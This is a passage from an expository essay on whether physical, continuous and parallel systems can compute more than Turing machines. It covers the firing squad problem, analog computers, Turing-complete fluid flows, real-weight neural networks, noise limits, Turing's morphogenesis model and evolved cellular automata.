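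| 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 73 billion kilometres | 2.8 days |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 83 million light years | 83 million years |

The time is still exponential in n. Vitanyi adds that wires make matters worse. In one popular design, each of 2ⁿ processors links directly to n others, and as n grows the wires take up nearly all the space.

The same reasoning gives a general limit on parallel work. Let each part of a device take up one unit of volume and perform at most one operation per tick of a clock, and let signals travel at most one unit of length per tick. Someone puts a question to the device at one point and wants the answer there within t ticks. A part at distance r can't receive any news of the question before tick r, and must send off its result by tick t − r. It can therefore help only if r is at most t/2, and only for t − 2r ticks. The parts that can help lie in a sphere of radius t/2,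 so there are at most about (π/6)t³ of them. Adding up the operations they have time for gives

∫₀^(t/2) 4πr²(t − 2r) dr = (π/24)t⁴.

A machine that does one operation at a time could therefore do the same work in about t⁴ steps, up to a constant factor.

Chazelle and Monier (1983), in *Unbounded Hardware is Equivalent to Deterministic Turing Machines*, proved a version of this for circuits whose signals have a limited speed. If a circuit has N inputs and outputs and runs for time T, a Turing machine can simulate it in a number of steps proportional to NT³ for a flat circuit, or NT⁴ for a three-dimensional one. These bounds assume a tape with as many dimensions as the circuit, but the simulation would still take polynomial time on an ordinary tape. They conclude that no amount of hardware can solve a problem in polynomial time if a single machine can't. Their proof relies on locality, as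 Gandy's theorem does, and covers ordinary digital parts but not quantum computers, which no one knows how to simulate in polynomial time.

Heat lowers the limit further. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, calculates that a region with volume V and surface area A can sustain computation at a rate at most proportional to √(AV), or to A if the computation is irreversible.

A polynomial gain can still be enormous. For t = 1,000, the formula allows about 130 billion operations. If the parallel device takes one second, a machine that performs the operations one at a time at the same clock rate takes about four years. This difference doesn't affect whether a problem is in P, but it matters to anyone who needs the answer soon.

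### The firing squad

In 1957 the mathematician John Myhill posed a puzzle that is entirely about timing. According to Umeo et al., it arose from the need to switch on all the parts of a self-reproducing machine at the same time.

The soldier at one end of a row of n soldiers is the general. Each soldier is a cell in a one-dimensional cellular automaton and sees only its immediate neighbours. At the start, the general is active and all the others are at rest. All the cells must enter the "fire" state for the first time at the same step. The same rules, with a fixed number of states, must work for a row of any length, so a cell can't simply count to n.

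Marvin Minsky and the computer scientist John McCarthy found the first solution. The general sends out two signals, one that moves one cell per step and another that moves one cell every three steps. The fast signal bounces off the far end and meets the slow one in the middle of the row. They meet after about 3n/2 steps, when the fast signal has covered n + n/2 cells and the slow one n/2.

The cell in the middle (or the middle two, if n is even) now acts as a new general and sends a pair of signals each way. These find the middle of each half, which takes half as long as before. The process repeats until every cell is a general, and then they all fire. The total is about

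3n/2 + 3n/4 + 3n/8 + … = 3n steps.

In a row of 1,000 cells, the signals meet at the middle after about 1,500 steps and at the quarter points after about 2,250, and the whole row fires after about 3,000.

No solution can take fewer than 2n − 2 steps, the time a signal needs to travel from the general to the far end and back. If the general fired sooner, nothing at the far end could have affected it yet, so it would fire at the same step in a much longer row. The most distant soldiers in that row would not yet have received any signal, so they could not fire with the general, and the rules would fail.

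Eiichi Goto reached this minimum in 1962 with several thousand states, and Jacques Mazoyer later reached it with six. *Firing Squad Synchronization Problem* lists 718 more six-state solutions that researchers found by computer in 2018, and millions that others found in 2020. *The Firing Squad Problem* gives a complete run for 11 soldiers, in which the first signal reaches the far end at step 10 and everyone fires at step 20. If the general stands k places from the nearer end, the minimum falls to 2n − 2 − k, so a general in the middle of the 11 can have them all fire at step 15.

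We can't state the soldiers' task as a function from inputs to outputs, because the output would be the same whether they fired together or one after another. The input would be a row of n cells and the output a row of n cells that have all fired. A one-tape Turing machine can produce that output by moving along its tape and writing "fire" on each square, but it changes at most one square per step, so its own squares can never all fire together.

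Vitanyi calls tasks of this kind "distributed control" and says they make no sense for a single sequential machine. Other examples are choosing a leader among identical processors and making sure that two processors never use the same resource at once.

The firing squad problem is still easier than what real networks have to do, because its soldiers already count in step. Real processors have separate clocks, which drift apart. Without any clock, a processor can't tell a crashed neighbour from a slow one. In practice, a processor sets a timer when it sends a message and resends the message if no reply arrives in time. This works only if there are limits on how much faster one clock can run than another and on how many clock ticks a message can take.

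### Two machines on one tape

When machines don't share a clock, their timing can affect even the output. Jack Copeland and Richard Sylvan gave an example in 1999, which Copeland and Shagrir explain in more detail. Two Turing machines share a blank tape. The first writes only 1s, the second writes only 0s, and each writes on the next free square whenever it is ready. If both are ready at once, the first has priority. Here are two possible timings:

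| First machine writes at times | Second machine writes at times | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 10101010… |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 4, 8, 12, 16, … | 110110110… |

Both machines have the same rules in each case, so the rules alone don't determine what ends up on the tape.

If the delays between operations are Turing-computable for both machines, a single Turing machine can compute what they write on the tape. But suppose a 0 follows the i-th 1 exactly when Turing machine number i halts on a blank tape. If the second and third machines halt and the first and fourth don't, the tape begins 110101. Anyone who reads the whole tape can solve the halting problem for blank tapes, although each of the two machines writing it performs a trivial task.

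This works only if the delays already contain the answers. Copeland and Shagrir imagine a universe in which such timing is a brute fact, perhaps because time runs differently at one of the machines. Arrighi and Dowek's premises that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and always would exclude such a universe, and nobody has evidence that we live in one. The example therefore gives no reason to expect cells or brains to compute uncomputable functions. The ordinary timings in the table matter more for biology, because they show that even a complete list of each part's rules can leave out something about the whole.

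Dodig-Crnkovic goes further and argues that a Turing machine can't adequately model a system whose parts run at randomly varying speeds. No Turing machine could predict the tape in that case, but the obstacle is randomness, as with radioactive decay. A Turing machine that receives the delays as input can still work out the result.

Without a shared time, some events also have no definite order. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed describing the events in a network by a partial order, in which a message is sent before it arrives but many events on different computers have no order relative to each other. A Turing machine's steps, in contrast, always form a single sequence.

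### Right answers at the wrong time

Engineers face this problem whenever a computer controls something physical. *Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2006) argues that time in the physical world passes whether or not a program is ready, and that many things happen at once. The models programmers work with leave out both facts. Under these models, a car's computer that calculates the right braking force one second too late to prevent a crash has still run its program correctly.

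Lee says in a talk that in all widely used programming languages, whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on how long it takes. Programmers also can't easily work out the timing from the program. In *Absolutely Positively on Time*, Lee explains that counting a modern processor's cycles is extremely difficult, partly because some data is in fast memory and some in slow, and partly because the processor starts on instructions before determining whether they are needed. He concludes that even the standard notion of "computable" is at odds with the requirements of systems in which timing matters.

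Lee's complaint is that programs don't specify timing. Engineers still build systems that meet deadlines. Lee describes a factory printing press whose network uses standard internet protocols and delivers messages within a reliable time limit, but its designers had to arrange this outside the programming language.

A model of computation can include time and still have separate states. Lee's *Computing needs time* (2009) cites the timed automata that Rajeev Alur and David Dill described in 1994. These are finite automata with clocks, and their rules can depend on what a clock shows, such as "if the brake signal arrived less than 10 milliseconds ago, move to the braking state". In *Time for All Programs, Not Just Real-Time Programs*, Lee and Lohstroh (2021) want to make time part of the meaning of ordinary software too, so that programmers can state which events must be simultaneous and which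 must come first.

### Inputs that depend on earlier outputs

A standard Turing machine receives its whole input before it starts, and nothing outside can affect it until it stops. The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued that this excludes most of what modern computers do, and that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. Dodig-Crnkovic, who agrees with them, compares the standard machine to a closed system in physics. She thinks models of living things must be open and explicitly include the environment.

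A guessing game shows what interaction adds. Someone thinks of a whole number from 1 to 100, and a program tries to find it by asking only whether it is greater than a number the program picks. The program never needs more than seven questions if it can choose each one after hearing the previous answer, because each answer can rule out about half of the remaining numbers, but it needs 99 if it must write down all its questions in advance. The list of answers can't exist before the game starts, because it depends on which questions the program asks.

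Still, a Turing machine can compute the best strategy, which is a function from the answers so far to the next question. A machine that keeps its tape between turns can play the game. In *Are there new models of computation?*, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) dispute Wegner and Eugene Eberbach's claim that "interaction machines" and some related systems go beyond Turing machines.

Cockshott and Michaelson have the better case about computing power. A Turing machine that can carry out each turn can also reproduce any finite exchange, given the list of inputs. Anything uncomputable would have to come from the environment through those inputs, as it does from the delays in Copeland and Sylvan's example. But Wegner and Goldin are right that an interactive task differs from calculating a single function, because success depends on what the program does at each moment, while it can still affect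 what happens next.

### Time as a variable

The Turing machine's definition doesn't include physical time, but a program can represent time with numbers. To simulate the two machines that share a tape, a program can record when each will next be ready to write. It finds the earlier time, writes that machine's digit, adds the delay before that machine's next operation, and repeats. The program can also store distances as numbers and use them to calculate when each signal arrives. Copeland and Shagrir accept that if a clock follows computable laws, the starting description of a machine can include everything relevant about its timing.

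A simulation can run slower than the system it describes, so before a computer can control a real car, someone has to connect it to the brakes and make sure it responds to road conditions in time.

Licata can still object that a Turing machine's own steps don't explain the timing it calculates. The firing squad of 11 soldiers needs 20 steps because a signal has to travel 10 places and return. A Turing machine that simulates the row also calculates that everyone fires at step 20, but it takes hundreds of its own steps. The row of soldiers described in the program explains the timing, and the movements of the Turing machine's head add nothing to that explanation.

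## Does it matter that physics is written in continuous quantities?

A Turing machine can simulate the firing squad exactly, because the soldiers also change in discrete steps. But physicists usually describe positions, voltages and concentrations with real numbers that vary smoothly, and no tape can hold all the digits of a typical real number. Licata's sixth premise is that neither theory nor experiment favours discrete descriptions over continuous ones.

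Turing regarded discrete machines as idealisations. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that all machinery can be regarded as continuous, but that it is usually best to treat a machine as discrete when possible. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he added that strictly speaking there are no discrete machines, because "everything really moves continuously". He gave the example of a light switch, which passes through intermediate positions that we can ignore for most purposes.

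He also saw that the idealisation is useful for prediction. In a machine that we can treat as discrete, small errors don't grow, so knowing its state fairly accurately now lets us know it fairly accurately many steps later. In other physical systems, small errors can grow so much that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

Turing considered the objection that the nervous system isn't a discrete machine. A small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse that leaves it, so perhaps no discrete machine could imitate a brain. He replied with the example of a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser. If asked for π, it gives a slightly inaccurate answer, and a digital computer can't predict which one. But the computer could choose at random among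 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

This reply is about outputs, and it requires only the right sort of answer with the right probability. It leaves open whether a continuous system could produce something that no Turing machine can approximate. To settle that, we need to define what it means to compute with real numbers.

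### Computable numbers and functions

A real number x is computable if some Turing machine, given any whole number n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of x. The numbers √2 and π are computable, although their digits never end. Most real numbers aren't computable, because there are only countably many Turing machines. One uncomputable number is the number whose binary digits list the answers to the halting problem.

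A function f is computable if a Turing machine can calculate f(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ, for any n, given access to approximations to x of any desired accuracy. The number x itself need not be computable. Its approximations could come from a measuring instrument, for instance.

The machine must produce its output after reading only finitely many approximations to the input, and that output has to be correct for every other number that fits them. Every computable function is therefore continuous. A function that is 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards isn't computable, because if the input is exactly ½, every approximation also fits some number slightly below ½.

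### Chaos and the doubling map

The doubling map is a simple example of chaos. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the digit that crosses the point. For example, 0.10110 becomes 0.0110.

After 50 steps, the first three binary digits are the ones that started in places 51, 52 and 53, so predicting them requires 53 bits of the starting value. An initial error of 2⁻⁵³ doubles at every step and reaches one eighth by step 50. If the number is a position in metres on a one-metre track, that initial error is much smaller than the radius of a proton.

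Prediction fails in practice because nobody could measure the starting position precisely enough. But a Turing machine that has the position's binary digits only needs to shift them, and to predict the position t steps ahead to k bits of precision, it needs the first t + k digits. Chaos means that predicting further ahead takes more digits, but the map is still computable.

Technically, the map isn't computable on the interval, because it jumps from nearly 1 to 0 as x passes ½, and computable functions can't have jumps. Joining the ends of the interval to form a circle removes the jump by making 0 and 1 the same point.

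A program with fixed precision eventually gives wrong results. If it stores 53 binary digits, it has discarded them all after 53 steps and outputs 0 from then on, whereas almost every true starting value leads to a sequence that never settles down. The error comes from the program's limited memory, and a Turing machine can avoid it by reading more digits.

### An analog computer with the power of a Turing machine

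In 1941 the American mathematician Claude Shannon described an idealised version of the differential analyser, which he had operated. His general purpose analog computer has units that supply constants, add, multiply and integrate, where integrating means adding up a quantity continuously over time. Two integrators wired in a loop solve the equations

u′ = −v, v′ = u, with u(0) = 1 and v(0) = 0,

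so that u traces out cos t and v traces out sin t. After mathematicians had repaired gaps in Shannon's argument, they showed that the machine generates exactly the functions that appear in solutions of equations of the form y′ = p(y), where y is a list of quantities and p is a list of polynomials.

Shannon's analog machine can't generate the Gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the whole numbers, although a Turing machine can compute it. But Shannon's machine has to output the exact value of f(t) at time t, while a Turing machine can run longer to improve its approximation. Despite this difference, researchers long took the Gamma function as evidence that analog computers are weaker than digital ones.

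Bournez, Campagnolo and colleagues (2011), in *Polynomial differential equations compute all real computable functions on computable compact intervals*, gave the analog machine the same freedom. The user sets x as part of the starting condition. One quantity, yᵢ, approaches f(x), while another, yⱼ, falls towards 0 and limits the remaining error:

|f(x) − yᵢ(t)| ≤ yⱼ(t).

They proved that if all the constants are computable, an analog machine can compute a function in this sense on a closed interval with computable endpoints if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. The Gamma function now counts as computable on both machines.

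To prove half of this, they had to make smoothly changing quantities behave like a Turing machine. We can illustrate the method with the adding machine from the first section. We write a blank as 0, the digit 0 as 1 and the digit 1 as 2. Two whole numbers can then represent the tape, one for everything to the left of the head and one for the square under the head and everything to its right. In both numbers, the squares nearest the head are the last digits. When the head is on the third digit of 1011, the numbers are 21 and 22. Moving right shifts the last digit of the second number to the end of the first, giving 212 and 2.

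Continuous quantities drift, so the analog machine has to keep pulling them back to whole numbers. The function

σ(x) = x − 0.2 sin(2πx)

does this. It takes 22.1 to about 21.98, and a second application gives about 22.004. Two sets of variables then take turns. While one stays almost still and serves as a memory, the other moves to the next configuration. Smooth equations thus produce the discrete behaviour that Turing described in switches.

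### Measuring the cost of a continuous computation

The equivalence above ignores cost. Seconds are a poor measure of it, as Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, explain, because one can speed up a continuous system just by changing its equations. Suppose y′ = f(y) describes some computation. In the system

y′ = f(y)z, z′ = z, with z(0) = 1,

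y reaches at time t the value that it previously reached at time eᵗ. After 20 seconds, it has got as far as the original system would in about 15 years. But z has grown to 485 million, and if z is a voltage, nobody could build the device.

They instead measure the work a computation takes by the length of the curve that all the quantities, including z, trace out together. Speeding up the motion along a curve doesn't shorten it, and the growth of z adds length. By this measure, a problem belongs to P, the class that Turing machines solve in polynomial time, exactly when a polynomial differential equation solves it along a curve of polynomial length. The same equivalence holds for computing real functions on a closed interval.

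Time in seconds becomes a fair measure again if every quantity has to stay within fixed limits, as chemical concentrations do. *Bounded Analog Complexity* (2026) develops a complexity theory for this case, with physical time as the resource, because no resource use can be hidden in a variable that grows forever. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) report in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that the memory a Turing machine needs also has a continuous counterpart, the precision with which an analog machine must maintain its quantities.

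A differential equation and its step-by-step approximation can behave very differently. For example, if z′ = 1 − 2z and z starts at 0, z approaches ½ as a continuous flow but alternates forever between 0 and 1 in steps of size 1. The latest result, *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (Bournez, 2026), constructs a single polynomial rule for each Turing machine that halts on every input. The rule performs the machine's computation both as a continuous flow and in steps of any size up to 1. It tolerates small disturbances, but these must be smaller when the computation needs more memory. The construction is far too elaborate to be a practical design.

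These theorems support Licata's sixth premise but make it less useful to him. If discrete and continuous machines compute the same functions with comparable resources, we have no general reason to prefer one description or to expect different outputs from a system just because it is continuous. Analog models may still be better at representing timing and explaining mechanisms. Shannon's machine produces the value for time t at time t, and all its units work at once. Ulmann and colleagues point out that the same kind of equation also describes networks of chemical reactions, so a biologist can often write an analog model whose variables are the concentrations in the cell.

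### Fluids that simulate Turing machines

Some equations of ordinary physics also have solutions that can carry out any computation. In the early 1990s, the physicist Cristopher Moore asked whether a moving fluid could compute. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a flow of an ideal fluid, without viscosity, that can. The flow is steady, so the velocity at each point never changes. It fills a three-dimensional sphere on which they chose how to measure distance.

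A particle that starts on a disk cutting across such a flow travels round and crosses the disk again somewhere else. The flow is arranged so that each return acts like a step of a Turing machine. The particle's position on the disk encodes the tape, much as a number encodes a string of digits in the doubling map. Whether the particle ever enters a given region depends on whether the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting point and region, whether the particle will get there.

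Other constructions remove some of the artificial features and add new ones:

- *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) covers flows that change over time, but in a space that may have as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.
- *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a steady flow in ordinary three-dimensional space. It survives only disturbances that fade quickly with distance.
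- Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, allow any amount of viscosity. They choose flows in which the viscous term of the equations is zero, and they generally have to deform the geometry of the space substantially.
- *Computable functions as Reeb flows* (2026) continues the work with a family of flows closely related to steady motions of an ideal fluid.

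Part of the motivation is the mathematician Terence Tao's proposal to use computation inside a fluid to make the fluid's equations break down in finite time. In *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (2025), González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas called this a dream that nobody had yet achieved.

None of these flows computes more than a Turing machine does. Their behaviour is undecidable in the same way as the Game of Life, where each step follows a simple rule but no algorithm can always predict the long-run outcome. The flows also need extraordinary precision. If a position on a disk stores a long tape, squares far from the head correspond to tiny differences in position, which the random motion of molecules in a real fluid would soon erase.

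### A wave that becomes uncomputable

In 1981, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards raised a more serious challenge. They described a wave in three-dimensional space whose height is a computable function of position at time 0 and a continuous but uncomputable function of position at time 1. The wave obeys the standard wave equation, which physicists use for sound and light.

The trick depends on focusing. Suppose a wave travels at speed 1, starts at rest, and has an initial height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from the centre. Its height at the centre at time t is

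f(t) + t f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. Ripples from all directions arrive together, and their slopes matter as well as their heights. If f(r) is 10⁻⁶ sin(10⁶r), the ripples are only a millionth of a unit high, but their slope reaches 1, and so they can build up to a height of about 1 at the centre. A function can be computable even if its slope isn't, and the example of Pour-El and Richards takes advantage of this.

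The computer scientist Klaus Weihrauch, who studied the problem with Ning Zhong, considers three ways someone might use such a wave to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. The first is to prepare the initial wave exactly, but Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, argues that measurements can guarantee only finitely many of its properties. The second is to run a series of experiments whose starting heights get closer and closer to the right ones. The results need not converge, because waves with nearly the same heights can have very different slopes.

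The third way is to match the slopes as well. The results then do approach the uncomputable wave, but the experimenter needs a list of the correct slopes, which no Turing machine can produce. Weihrauch and Zhong proved that a Turing machine can calculate the later wave if it receives suitable information about the slopes along with the heights. On this account, the uncomputability is already present in the slopes of the starting wave rather than created by the wave equation.

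Weihrauch thinks it very unlikely that anyone could build a wave computer of this kind, though he says it isn't clear what would be enough to show that an experiment is impossible. He also reports Zhong's proof that the Schrödinger equation for a single quantum particle is computable, given a suitable notion of computability for the particle's states.

### Neural networks with endless digits

Licata's account of natural computation draws on the work of Hava Siegelmann, who studied networks of continuous neurons with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag in the 1990s. At each step, a neuron in these networks adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Its new value is 0 if the sum is negative, 1 if it is greater than 1, and the sum itself otherwise. Unlike the McCulloch–Pitts nets from Arbib's textbook, these networks don't need a tape to match a Turing machine, because a single neuron can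 store a string of any length in the digits of its value.

For example, we can store the string 1011 as a base-4 number by writing 3 for each 1 and 1 for each 0. This gives 0.3133, or 223/256. To read the first symbol, the network calculates 4 × 223/256 − 2, which is more than 1, so the reading neuron outputs 1. If the first symbol were 0, the result would be negative or zero and the neuron would output 0. To remove the symbol, the network calculates 4 × 223/256 − 3 = 31/64, which is 0.133 in base 4. Two neurons that store strings this way can hold the two sides of a tape, and a few more can carry out the rules. If all the weights are fractions, such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

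If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks become far more powerful. With the right weight and enough time, a network could answer any yes-or-no question about strings. For example, the digits of a weight could list the answers to the halting problem, and the network could read them off one at a time.

Siegelmann believes that nature uses this power. In *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity*, she argues that a Turing machine computes only what someone has programmed it to compute, so learning and adaptation require a stronger, "super-Turing" kind of computation. Her examples include identical twins whose gene activity diverges as they age, and memories that change after people recall them. She also argues that Turing was looking for such a model, citing his interest in machines that learn and in computers with a random element.

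The argument doesn't work, because a fixed program can change its own behaviour. A universal Turing machine stores its program on its tape and can rewrite it in response to new data. In 1950, Turing wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. The computers he proposed to teach were digital, and he called the computer with a random element a variant of the digital computer. Even Licata counts a fully described learning robot as computable. Adaptation may be a good reason to want another kind of model, but it isn't evidence of greater computing power.

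Martin Davis's more basic objection was that the networks produce uncomputable outputs only because someone has put an uncomputable number into their weights. A Turing machine with the same digits on an extra tape could give the same answers. He also pointed out that no scientific observation could give us a real number to full precision (*In Memory of Martin Davis*, 2024).

Davis also argued, less convincingly, that nobody could verify a hypercomputer because we would only ever see finitely many of its outputs. Finitely many outputs can't prove that a pocket calculator would add every pair of numbers correctly either. We trust the calculator because we have a well-tested theory of how it works, and a similar theory could in principle support a hypercomputer. The problem with the real-weight networks is that we have no such theory of how to obtain the weights.

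### How long must the user wait?

Robin Gandy looked for an objection that would cover analog machines in general. His unpublished 1993 manuscript focuses on how long a user must wait for the answer.

The objection to Kieu's method is that a Turing machine could simulate the device for any safe running time the user can calculate. The same objection applies to every analog device that follows computable laws from a starting condition the user can prepare, provided the device's answer is clearly a yes or a no, so that an approximate simulation is enough. If no computable function gives a safe running time, a user who is still waiting for a yes can't tell "no" from "not yet".

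The halting problem is an extreme example. Among Turing machines with five working states and two symbols that halt on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. As the number of states increases, this maximum grows faster than any computable function, so the user of a halting-problem device has no formula for when to give up.

Gandy's argument doesn't exclude an uncomputable process that nobody can use. *Computing over the Reals* makes the related point that a physical system isn't a more powerful computer just because it is hard to simulate.

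### What noise does to continuous memory

All the proposals for more powerful continuous machines rely on digits far beyond those we can measure. Noise in real devices also changes the digits. If noise can shift a neuron's value by up to a thousandth, the neuron can reliably store only about four of the base-4 digits in the example above.

Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* turns this observation into a theorem. It proves that a fixed system can recognise only sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise if its quantities stay within a bounded range and change in steps, with random noise after each step. The noise can be arbitrarily weak, provided it spreads each state over a range of values in a reasonably smooth way. The result holds even if the system uses arbitrary real weights, runs for any length of time, and need only give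 right answers with some fixed probability above one half.

A finite automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because it needs to remember only "even" or "odd". It can't recognise palindromes of every length, since it would have to remember an arbitrarily long first half. The power of a neural network of fixed size therefore depends heavily on its weights and on noise:

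| Weights | Noise | The network is as powerful as |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | None | A finite automaton |
| Fractions | None | A Turing machine |
| Any real numbers | None | A Turing machine with an unlimited list of answers |
| Any real numbers | Any smooth noise, however weak | A finite automaton |

Noise in a bounded system thus removes ordinary Turing power as well as hypercomputation. A system that can grow without limit can recover Turing power. *Computability with polynomial differential equations* (Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu, 2008) shows that such equations can simulate a universal Turing machine despite bounded noise. In the encoding with whole numbers such as 21 and 22, long tapes need large numbers, but neighbouring numbers stay one unit apart, so the machine can correct small errors. Gács's noisy row of cells avoids the limit by having as many cells as the computation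 requires, but real analog machines and real tapes have limited space.

*Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) defines a noisy system's memory as the most information that its state at one moment can carry over to the next. For a single quantity between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε, this is about log₂(1/ε) bits, give or take a constant. Noise of a thousandth leaves roughly 10 bits, and reducing the noise by a factor of a trillion adds only about 40 more.

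Braverman and colleagues propose that memory limits what a physical system can compute, even if it runs forever. Their space-bounded Church–Turing thesis states that a system with s bits of memory can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with an amount of tape that grows no faster than some fixed power of s. This is a conjecture about physics, but they prove an important part of it for mathematical models. Some noiseless systems have long-run statistics, such as the share of time they spend in each region, that no Turing machine can compute. They prove that if a system is confined to a compact space (roughly, one that finitely many small regions can cover), adding any amount of the kind of random noise they study makes these statistics computable. They also show that the calculation needs very little memory for systems with a fixed number of dimensions, smooth computable laws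 and bell-shaped noise.

Two of Licata's claims conflict. He says that noise is always present in natural computation and is a resource for it, but he also credits continuous systems with solving problems that are undecidable for Turing machines. The real-weight networks solve such problems only if they have no noise at all. Noise may well help an organism explore its surroundings or switch between states, but it destroys the fine digits that this kind of hypercomputer would have to read.

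In the doubling map, random noise of about a thousandth at each step erases nearly all trace of the starting value within about ten steps. Nobody could predict the first three binary digits 50 steps ahead, however precisely they had measured the start. But in the long run, each of the eight possible combinations comes up one time in eight. A digital computer with a source of random bits can produce sequences with the same probabilities, just as Turing's computer could give the differential analyser's answers for π.

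## How do physical systems compute with patterns spread over space and time?

Sixteen years after he defined his machine, Turing (1952), in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, proposed a model of how a mass of identical cells could develop a pattern, such as the ring of tentacles on the small freshwater animal *Hydra*. In the model, differential equations describe how chemicals react with one another and diffuse through the tissue. Unlike a Turing machine, the model has no tape, rule table or separate symbols.

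### How chemicals form a pattern

A very young embryo is nearly a perfect sphere. Turing argued that it can grow into a horse because small random differences are always present, and some of them grow if the chemistry is unstable. Without those differences, an embryo whose chemicals only react and diffuse should stay a perfect sphere.

His simplest example has two neighbouring cells that both contain the chemicals X and Y. Reactions produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so X promotes both chemicals and Y suppresses both. If every concentration is 1, nothing changes. X flows towards the cell that has less of it at 0.5 times the difference between the cells, and Y does so at 4.5 times the difference. Suppose a random disturbance leaves the first cell with slightly more of each:

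| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the first cell | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Concentration in the second cell | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Rate at which reactions add to the first cell | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Rate at which diffusion removes it from the first cell | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Net gain of the first cell | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The second cell loses what the first one gains, so the difference between them grows, doubling about every 0.35 units of time until the second cell runs out of X.

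Diffusion normally evens out differences, but here it creates one. A single cell with these reactions would recover from a small disturbance, because extra X soon produces enough Y to suppress it. When the cell has a neighbour, most of the extra Y leaks into the neighbour first and suppresses X there instead. The disturbance grows only because Y spreads faster than X. If Y, like X, flowed at 0.5 times the difference between the cells, the first cell would gain Y at a rate of 0.20 instead of 0.04, and the disturbance would die away.

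The general condition concerns small departures from equilibrium, x and y. Suppose the reactions change x at the rate ax + by and y at the rate cx + dy. Without diffusion, the chemistry is stable if a + d < 0 and ad − bc > 0. If X diffuses at rate μ and Y at rate ν, a stable chemistry still forms a pattern in a large enough tissue if

aν + dμ > 2√(μν(ad − bc)).

In the example, a = 5, b = −6, c = 6 and d = −7, so the left side is 19 and the right side is 3. If μ and ν are equal, the left side is μ(a + d), which is negative, so no pattern can form.

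On a ring of cells, the result can be evenly spaced peaks. The reactions and diffusion rates set a preferred spacing, and the actual spacing is as close to this as a whole number of peaks allows. If the circumference is 5.2 times the preferred spacing, the ring will usually have five peaks. The random disturbance affects where they appear.

A Turing machine could calculate all of this, and Turing worked out one dappled pattern by hand in a few hours. The ring has five peaks because of its size and how much faster Y spreads than X. As with the firing squad, the steps of the calculation don't explain the result.

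The advantage over a Turing-machine description is therefore explanatory, and it depends on whether real tissues work this way. Turing invented his reactions to keep the argument simple, and he called his model of the embryo "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". The model has still been very influential. In *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, Ball (2015) traces its impact on biology, chemistry and fields as distant as criminology.

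### Voting without a counter

Turing's ring develops a pattern, but nobody encodes a question in it or decodes an answer. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, gave a ring of 149 cells a task with a right answer. Each cell starts either on or off, and within about 300 steps all the cells must reach the state that most of them started in. Each cell responds only to its own state and those of the three nearest cells on either side.

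A computer with a counter can tell whether most of the 149 cells are on by reading each cell once. No cell in the ring can count, because it can store only "on" or "off". The obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of the seven cells in its neighbourhood, failed in all 10,000 random trials. Where a large block of on cells meets a large block of off cells, each cell at the border already matches the majority in its neighbourhood, so the border never moves.

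Seven cells, each on or off, have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. A rule assigns on or off to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Mitchell and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm. It started with 100 random rules and tested each on 100 starting patterns. It kept the best 20 unchanged and created 80 new rules by combining parts of the rule tables from pairs of those 20, then making two random changes to each new rule. It repeated this process for 100 generations.

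In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das describe how 300 such runs ended. Eleven produced rules that nearly always give the same answer. Another 280 produced rules that expand a solid block of about seven on cells (or off cells) until it fills the ring. Such a block is some evidence of a majority, but a long ring is likely to contain one by chance whichever state is in the majority. The other nine runs produced rules that use a better method, based on moving boundaries.

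The table shows how often three rules gave the right answer when a coin toss set each cell's starting state. These starting patterns are the hardest, because close to half the cells are on. A rule that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the local majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expand a block | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
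| Use moving boundaries | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |

The best rules of this kind that anyone knew of at the time scored about 85% on 149 cells.

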